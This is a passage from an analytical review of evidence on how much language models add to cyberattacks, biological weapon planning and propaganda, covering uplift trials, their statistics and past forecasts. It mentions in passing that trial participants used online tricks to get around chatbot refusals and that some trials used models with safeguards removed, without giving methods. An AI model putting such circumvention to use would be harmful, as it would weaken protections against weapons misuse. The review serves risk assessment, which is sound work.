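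Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI calculated that one long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

Anthropic's restriction still gave defenders time to find and fix thousands of vulnerabilities before an open model caught up. But a fix only protects people who have installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before the updates had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and a capable open model shortens the time that users have to update.

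In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for vulnerabilities, provided that defenders kept better access to the best tools and invested in using them. Defenders still have better tools, since the best closed models remain months ahead of open ones, and Project Glasswing was a large investment. But an attacker only needs a model good enough to exploit whatever a particular organisation has left unfixed. Kapoor and colleagues' condition has so far been met for the makers of major software, but much less clearly for the many organisations that are slow to install updates.

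## Controlled trials in biology

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability on a test computer, but they cannot ethically ask volunteers to try to make a biological weapon. Instead, they set harmless or partial tasks, such as answering questions, writing a plan on paper or doing ordinary laboratory work. They measure uplift by comparing people who have a language model with people who have only the internet, so the results bear directly on marginal risk. Two trials published in January 2024 found no statistically significant uplift from 2023 models. Later trials found large gains on questions and plans, but much smaller and less certain gains in laboratory work.

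### Two early studies without a control group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training, together with some instructors, formed three groups of three or four. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and pointed the groups to published methods. Two groups used tricks they found online to get around occasional refusals, and the third encountered no refusals.

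Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified a virus able to cause a pandemic, language models would put it within reach of many people, including people with hardly any laboratory experience. The exercise did establish that the safeguards of 2023 were weak, but an hour of conversation can't support a prediction that broad. No group used only a search engine, so nobody knows how much of the same material the students would have found without a chatbot. Nobody scored the answers either, and the paper relies on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a rigorous experiment and that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to causing a pandemic.

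The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* came closer to a comparison. OpenAI's outside experts tested GPT-4 on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and put a set of questions to both the model and search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought people without scientific training would benefit most. But OpenAI didn't report how many testers or questions there were. The testers were also experts, who can spot wrong answers that would mislead a beginner.

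The experts also found that GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical or wrong, especially when they were long or the expert had asked for instructions with many steps. OpenAI did not treat these errors as much of a safeguard, and warned that they often looked persuasive. Instead, it reassured readers that access to GPT-4 is not enough to make such weapons, because a person also needs materials and equipment that are hard to get. This is true of any program that only produces text, however capable, and of a textbook, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4 adds.

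### RAND's red-team exercise

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran the first published trial that compared language models with the internet alone. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested models available in summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers each played the attackers in one of four fictional scenarios involving groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Most teams were meant to include someone with experience in biology, someone used to language models and a strategist. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

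In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a model that RAND identified only as LLM A, and a third had the internet and another unnamed model, LLM B. Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and then scored it again. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, so that a good score on one could not make up for a very low score on the other.

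| Access | Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. No team, with or without a model, wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

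Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with, but said they had not measured how far beyond. DailyAI, a technology news site, quotes Mouton as saying that future models might close the gap.

One of two weaknesses that make the trial's result less reassuring than it looks is that the models often refused to help. Most teams with LLM A said it would not answer detailed questions, so they went back to search engines. Teams with LLM B got more answers but spent time coaxing it and checking what it said. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on, and we can't tell from the scores whether a model was unable to help or refused to.

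The other weakness is that scores varied between teams far more than the models could explain. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. RAND attributed that score to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model. Only four experts graded this team's plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, a spread from about 1 to 5 within one scenario would easily hide a moderate effect of the models.

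RAND also noted that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years involved a biological weapon, and that the median death toll of those 36 was zero. This is good reason to think such attacks are hard to carry out, but nearly all of those attackers worked without a language model, so we can't tell from the record how much one would help.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared the same month and tested individuals instead of teams. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4, so there were 25 people in each of four conditions. The biologists with GPT-4 had a special version that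 did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one.

Every participant did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. OpenAI based each task on a different biological agent so that nobody would learn a complete process. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

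Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than those without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 made no clear difference to how original the answers were, how hard people found the tasks or how long the tasks took. Each task took 20 to 30 minutes, so the tasks could not have reproduced the time savings of several hours reported in the system card.

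OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 offered "at most a mild uplift". Whether the differences counted as significant depended on the threshold. A researcher who runs 20 tests of a useless drug at the 5% level should expect one significant result by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each p-value has to fall below 0.005. OpenAI applied the correction because it had tested each measure, task and group separately. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

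Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and prominent critic of AI companies, argued that this was the wrong correction. In his view, it suits a search through many unrelated questions, but OpenAI had run the trial to answer one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. A single test of that question needs no correction, and according to OpenAI's own footnote, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant without one. Marcus also pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

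Marcus was right about the main test, but some of the supporting arguments are weaker. If the same five biologists would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus also compared the advantage that biologists with GPT-4 had on all five tasks to five coin flips all coming up tails, which happens 1 time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain stronger biologists would tend to do better on all of them. A larger trial of experts with a single test chosen in advance, which Marcus proposed, would avoid these problems.

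Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised the scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later correct steps, so someone with most of the answer could score about as low as someone with none. The trial may have understated GPT-4's help in other ways too. OpenAI switched off web browsing and other tools, the students spent time working around refusals, and some people who had the model never used it. On the other hand, the biologists used a version of GPT-4 that was not available to the public.

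### What a small trial can miss

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. A short calculation shows how large an effect would still be compatible with the data.

If each group has *n* people and their scores have a standard deviation of σ, each group's average has a standard error of σ/√*n*, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). A difference is significant in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A trial would detect a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors only half the time, because the observed difference falls below the true one as often as above it. The smallest effect that a trial will detect 80% of the time is 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or about 2.8σ√(2/*n*).

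| People in each group | Smallest effect found 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 0.2 |

With 25 people in each group, OpenAI's trial could easily miss an effect just under 0.8 standard deviations, which would lift the average person above more than three-quarters of those without the model. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and lower the smallest reliably detectable effect to 0.7 standard deviations, but correcting for ten tests would raise it to nearly 1. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many people, which is expensive because the experts cost $100 an hour, according to Walsh.

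RAND's trial was even weaker, because it gave each team a single score and its main comparison had only 12 teams. The test statistic that Mouton and colleagues published implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The trial would have reliably detected only a gain of 1.3 points or more, enough to move a plan from "significant flaws" well towards "several modest flaws".

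Many readers still took both trials as evidence of safety. The newsletter item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search". Walsh quotes RAND as announcing that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. Both statements were *unsound when made*. Even OpenAI's more careful "at most a mild uplift" went too far, because the estimate of 0.88 points was the middle of a range whose upper end might not have been mild.

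OpenAI recognised that standard statistical tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while someone looking for signs of danger should worry more about missing a real effect. A confidence interval is more useful here than a finding of "not significant", because it shows how large an effect would still be consistent with the trial's results.

### Knowledge: from below the experts to above them

Since 2023, models have improved fastest at answering questions. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023, and later came close to perfect scores on most of them.

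The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder. Virologists wrote its questions about practical problems in laboratory work, and a model has to pick every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the test came out in 2025, the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. The experts averaged about 22%. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 57%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests.

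The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack. Many of the questions include images, and some testers drop those questions. Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as virologists on the text-only questions, so that result isn't directly comparable with scores on the full test.

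Zhang and colleagues tested people because a model's own score doesn't show what a beginner can do with it. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 participants, most of whom did one coding task each, could program but had little experience of biology. The participants could use several leading models from mid-2025 and spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

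| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Across all the tests, the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some novices had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at prompting than the average person.

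The novices did no better with models on one long virology task, scoring 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage, which was in finding the right source. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result harder to interpret. On most of the other tests, the best model working alone beat the novices using models, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The uplift could grow as people learn to use the models better, even if the models stay the same.

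Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. This matches what the MIT students found three years earlier with much weaker models.

GPT-4's system card reported that the model's technical answers were too vague and unreliable to be of much use. That limit no longer holds, and neither does the reassurance that a language model adds little to what a beginner can learn from the internet.

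### Planning: fewer critical mistakes, but not none

In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment like RAND's with a stronger model that did not refuse requests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, so it evidently left out OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.

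According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects evidence about AI, people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, received "much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the control group. With about nine people in each group, a trial reliably detects only effects of 1.3 standard deviations or more. When a small trial does find a clear difference, chance may have made it look larger than it is, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

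Experts who probed Claude Opus 4 directly found "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding, according to Anthropic, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. Such errors became less common with later models but did not disappear. In a 2026 virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *RSP Evaluations*. Average scores ranged from 0.27 out of 1 for the control group to 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent.

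RAND's conclusion that models could not help with planning is therefore out of date. It may have been true of the models RAND tested, with their safeguards on, but the trial was too small to establish it. The separate finding that no team produced a workable plan has held up better. Even people using a leading model of 2026 made several critical mistakes on average, although an exceptional person might produce a much better plan.

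### Novices in a real laboratory

Written tests don't show whether someone can do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

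Participants attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers told them the goals but gave them no methods or human help. Those given access to models could choose among the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

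| Result | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Hong and colleagues chose the core tasks as their main measure before the trial began. Only four people with models and five without completed all three, so the models gave no significant advantage. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells and finished that task about six days sooner. But the significant result in the last row covers only people who kept coming, and looking at several tasks raises the chance that one will appear significant by luck.

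The main result is weak evidence about moderate effects because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it.

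Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher success rate on 21 of them. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large average benefit looks improbable.

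The participants' behaviour helps explain why the models' high test scores brought so little benefit in the lab. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for a DNA assembly task. Novices often could not spot these mistakes, though a virologist might have. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Participants who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, which suggests that asking more questions was not enough.

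### The dispute over hands-on skill

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Many assessments have treated it as a barrier that a language model can't remove. MITRE (2024), an American research organisation that works for the government, wrote that a lack of tacit knowledge, materials and equipment would hinder most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology. If so, a beginner with perfect instructions would still fail.

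In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that this belief creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb, and earlier efforts to write down how scientists produce viruses. From these cases they identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can put those things into words. They then held conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a known virus. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon.

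Brent and McKelvey's argument shows that tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier in every technical field, but the evidence for their larger conclusion is weaker. The bomb-maker is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and mistakes may matter less in chemistry than in work with living cells. He also succeeded without a language model, so his case is poor evidence of what a model adds. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote, but not whether a beginner could follow it in a laboratory.

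Hong and colleagues supplied part of that missing test, and their results support both sides. Around 95% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with expert-level models, which supports the view that good answers are not enough. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. And some of the failures at assembling DNA came from wrong information in the models' answers, which better models could correct. The trial shows that novices with mid-2025 models rarely completed the whole sequence, but they failed for a mixture of reasons, so it doesn't show that a lack of hands-on skill was what stopped them.

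The participants also had less chance to practise than a determined attacker might. They worked part-time for eight weeks, and the researchers did not let them study the tasks at home, whereas an attacker might practise for years. But their work was easier in other ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and did not ask anyone to join the separate tasks into one complete project. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials and complete the whole project, probably in secret.

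Trained biologists already have the hands-on skills that novices lack, so a trial of novices can't show how much a model would help someone who needs only knowledge. In 2024, OpenAI found larger gains among biologists than among students, although the biologists also had a less restricted model.

The reassuring claim that language models can't make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill has held for the models of mid-2025, but only in the sense that they gave novices no large gain. It is untested for the models of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes and can work as agents. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

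### Where developers now draw the line

By 2025, developers had changed what they required of the evidence. In early 2024, they had treated a lack of proof that a model helped as reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted that rapid progress on tests made it increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks from models expected soon. It also said that governments and companies keep key evidence about biological weapons confidential, so the published trials are only part of what developers know.

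Anthropic applied this stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy ties stronger safeguards to defined levels of danger, called AI Safety Levels. According to a summary of the company's *System card*, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of uplift covered by the third level, so it released the model with that level's safeguards. A month later, OpenAI told Axios that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk class in its own policy, as Fortune (2025) reported. The concern was that these models could help people with little scientific training.

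Anthropic now uses a lower threshold for help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not crossed the higher one.

Treating a model as past the lower threshold is a precaution and does not mean that Anthropic has shown a novice could build a weapon with it. The judgement about Mythos 5.2, like older reassurances, relies on something the model can't yet do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in November 2026, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

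## Forecasts of what later models would do

Some early assessments also predicted what later models would be able to do and how people would misuse them. They were mostly right that models would become more reliable and easier to use, but much less accurate about when this would happen, which weaknesses would disappear first, and what people would do with the better models.

### Predictions without dates

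In their 2019 report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues named four trends to watch, and all four continued. They expected language models to spread from servers to personal devices. Hugging Face had already run the smallest GPT-2 on Apple's mobile devices. Small open models on ordinary hardware can now write political posts in assigned personas, and no provider can see what people do with them.

They also expected users to gain more control over the text. Salesforce's CTRL model, for example, let users choose a genre, such as a news story or a review, with a code. Control did improve, but mostly without such codes. GPT-3 could imitate examples in the prompt, and developers then trained models to follow ordinary instructions, so DC Weekly's operators could ask for a cynical tone about NATO.

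Solaiman and colleagues expected more risk analysis too. In 2019 it was unclear how to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths, especially if users could fine-tune them. The team suggested comparing the time and expertise people need to produce text of a certain quality with and without a model. This difference is essentially uplift, which researchers later measured in the biology trials.

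The last trend was toward easier tools. Websites such as Talk to Transformer already let people try language models without programming. Solaiman and colleagues expected such tools to narrow the gap between less skilled and more skilled attackers without closing it. Guru and colleagues found in 2026 that technical skill poorly predicted the rest of an attacker's risk score, which fits this expectation well.

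These predictions were hard to get wrong because they had no dates or thresholds. Any improvement would have made text "more controllable". They were still useful, since anyone who believed them in 2019 had a reason not to rely on GPT-2's clumsiness to limit misuse for long.

In 2020, Brown and colleagues expected researchers to eventually develop models consistent and steerable enough to attract more interest from malicious actors. They also argued that such actors prefer cheap, easily deployed methods like phishing, and that language models would probably make these methods cheaper still. Attackers later used models for phishing, but attempts at misuse began before models became consistent. By March 2022, OpenAI had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 itself, including some who promoted dubious medical products, a use for which easy access mattered more than consistency.

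### An expert forecast about propaganda

The most detailed early forecast is the January 2023 study of influence operations by Goldstein and colleagues at OpenAI, Georgetown's CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They held a two-day workshop in October 2021 with 30 experts on disinformation, AI and policy, then did months of further research. They did not claim that the participants agreed with the result. They called their projections plausible futures rather than explicit forecasts, but they had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations.

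They organised their expectations with a framework by the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour and the content they spread.

| Expected change | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Actors: more people and groups run campaigns | One person in Bangladesh produced 300 false stories with Claude, but the known cases are too few to show a trend |
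| Actors: firms that sell propaganda gain ground | Companies in Israel and Istanbul had links to AI-assisted operations, but demand for such firms was already growing |
| Behaviour: campaigns grow because text is cheap | DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it adopted a model |
| Behaviour: existing tactics become cheaper, such as testing messages on one platform before using others | Operators saved work on translating, correcting and rewriting text |
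| Behaviour: new tactics appear, such as chatbots that talk to people one at a time | Chatbots persuade people in experiments, but known operations have relied mainly on posts, comments and articles |
| Content: messages become more credible and persuasive | GPT-3's propaganda was nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, and operators made fewer language mistakes |
| Content: propaganda becomes harder to discover | Models can vary the wording of every post, but AI companies have caught operators by monitoring their accounts |

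Some of the evidence available in 2023 came from small demonstrations. One researcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from the forum 4chan and had it post more than 30,000 messages there. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 when Idaho asked the public about a change to Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. Volunteers could not tell these comments from ones written by people. Researchers also sent 7,132 state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no clear difference on others. These cases showed that one person could flood a forum or a public consultation. But they were run by researchers and a student, so they were weak evidence of whether propagandists would do the same.

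Goldstein and colleagues also thought that models would let propagandists produce long articles without the risks of using human writers. Russian military intelligence had run a fake news site whose invented journalists plagiarised each other, which led an editor elsewhere to investigate. Another Russian group then hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, but some of them investigated the group and exposed it. A model can write a long article in seconds without plagiarising, and propagandists who use one do not need freelancers who might expose them.

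At least one Russian operation still hired people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators controlled a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know who ran it, and that much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mostly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior.

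This was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted whose impact it rated as Category 5. None of the five operations it described in May 2024 had scored above 2. The operators' accounts of their success should be treated with some caution, because intelligence agencies have a history of exaggerating what their influence operations achieve, as Goldstein and colleagues pointed out. Still, the highest-rated operation in OpenAI's reports used a language model largely for paperwork and left much of the public writing to people.

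Other recent operations are closer to the forecast. The Iranian one placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. Goldstein and colleagues expected this kind of cheap, varied commentary, although their study deliberately focused on text rather than images.

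### The questions the 2023 study left open

Goldstein and colleagues listed five unknowns that would affect how propagandists used language models. One was when easy tools for generating text would become public, which happened with ChatGPT's release two months before they published. Their description of the technology in 2022 already looked dated at publication, since they wrote that models offered little interactivity and that no free online tool generated the best available text at scale.

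Goldstein and colleagues also asked whether propagandists would do better with models built for influence operations than with general ones, and whether they would invest heavily in such models. So far, the known operators have mostly rented general models from companies. Musser's cost estimates help explain why, since training a model from scratch would have been worth the cost only for very large campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues had foreseen this possibility, noting that propagandists have little reason to pay for anything more advanced if large numbers of short posts are enough.

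Another unknown was whether governments or industries would develop norms against using models for propaganda. Whatever norms exist have not stopped operators linked to Russia, China and Iran. AI companies ban such use, but they can enforce the ban only on models they control.

The last unknown was which abilities useful for propaganda would emerge from research with other aims. Persuasion in conversation is the best example so far. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o made it more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, although nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to improve it for propaganda.

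Goldstein and colleagues were more confident that models would become more usable, reliable and efficient. Usability was a problem in 2022. A person who typed "What is 15 times 37?" might get another exam question instead of 555, because both are plausible ways to continue the text. Developers have since largely solved this by training models to follow instructions. Goldstein and colleagues said the benefit of tailoring messages to each reader was uncertain. Their caution was justified, since later experiments found that tailoring added little.

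### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) explains why it is easier to predict that models will improve than what they will learn to do. Developers measure a model's general performance by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, training data and parameters in the right proportions. It follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in computing power reduces it by about the same percentage. Developers can therefore estimate how much lower a larger model's loss will be before they pay to train it.

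Performance on a particular task can change much more abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues give three examples.

| Task | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gets 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
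| Writing programs that solve a set problem (a Google model) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

A language model's performance on a single task is harder to forecast than its average performance, just as the weather on a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. Any one task makes up a tiny part of what a model has learned to predict, so performance on it can jump while the average barely moves.

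Some of this suddenness comes from the way researchers measure success. If a model has to get three digits right and gets each one right independently with probability *p*, its chance of a correct sum is *p*³. Raising *p* from 20% to 43% and then to 93% would raise the share of correct sums from about 1% to 8% and then to 80%. Steady progress on each digit would look like a sudden leap to a tester who only counted correct sums. The gap in model sizes also makes the leap look more sudden, since GPT-3 has about 13 times as many parameters as the next largest model in the comparison and nobody tested the sizes in between.

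Many harmful tasks are also all-or-nothing, because an attack with a missing step usually fails. So even an assessor who knew that models were improving could be surprised when one completed a whole attack.

Ganguli and colleagues' second source of surprise is that people can ask a language model to do almost anything, so some abilities stay hidden until someone happens to ask for them. For example, a company fine-tuned GPT-3 for AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, and players found that the right inputs could get the model to discuss any subject. The game's developers had in effect given players access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

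Ganguli and colleagues warned that studies of harm in smaller models may not reflect what happens in larger ones. That would weaken the case for staged release, which relied on smaller versions to show what to expect from larger ones. Jack Clark co-wrote both their paper and the GPT-2 report.

Early researchers misjudged which limits would disappear first. In their 2022 summary of the technology, Goldstein and colleagues listed incoherent writing and invented facts together. Both counted as poor reliability, so it would have been natural to expect them to improve together. Developers have mostly fixed the incoherence, but even leading models still invent facts.

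OpenAI made a similar mistake about hacking in 2023, when it attributed GPT-4's weakness partly to hallucination. Later models learned to build exploits even though they still hallucinated. No one could have predicted from the smooth fall in loss that the ability to build exploits would come before an end to hallucination.

### Forecasts with dates

A few later studies asked experts for dates and percentages, which makes the forecasts much easier to score. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The survey asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident, and how various AI abilities would change that risk.

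The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which most experts expected the AI abilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. According to the paper, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years before the typical forecast. The institute thought it likely that models had also reached a second milestone, a strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

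The error matters because the experts had linked these abilities to the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the test. Taken literally, o3's result meant that the experts should have raised their estimate fivefold at once. They might also have decided that the test was easier, or less relevant to real danger, than they had assumed.

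The next forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted three core tasks with or without language models. The respondents were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

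| Share of novices who complete all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Part of the error came from underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner, regardless of AI. The median respondent expected almost twice as many people to succeed with the internet alone as actually did. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual results, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard a skill was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

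The respondents also expected the models to help more than they did, though the evidence against them is weaker on this point. They thought the models would make success a little more than twice as likely, and the trial was too small to rule that out. The trial does rule out the success rate they predicted for people with models. They predicted 27%, which would have been about 21 of the 77 people, and only four succeeded.

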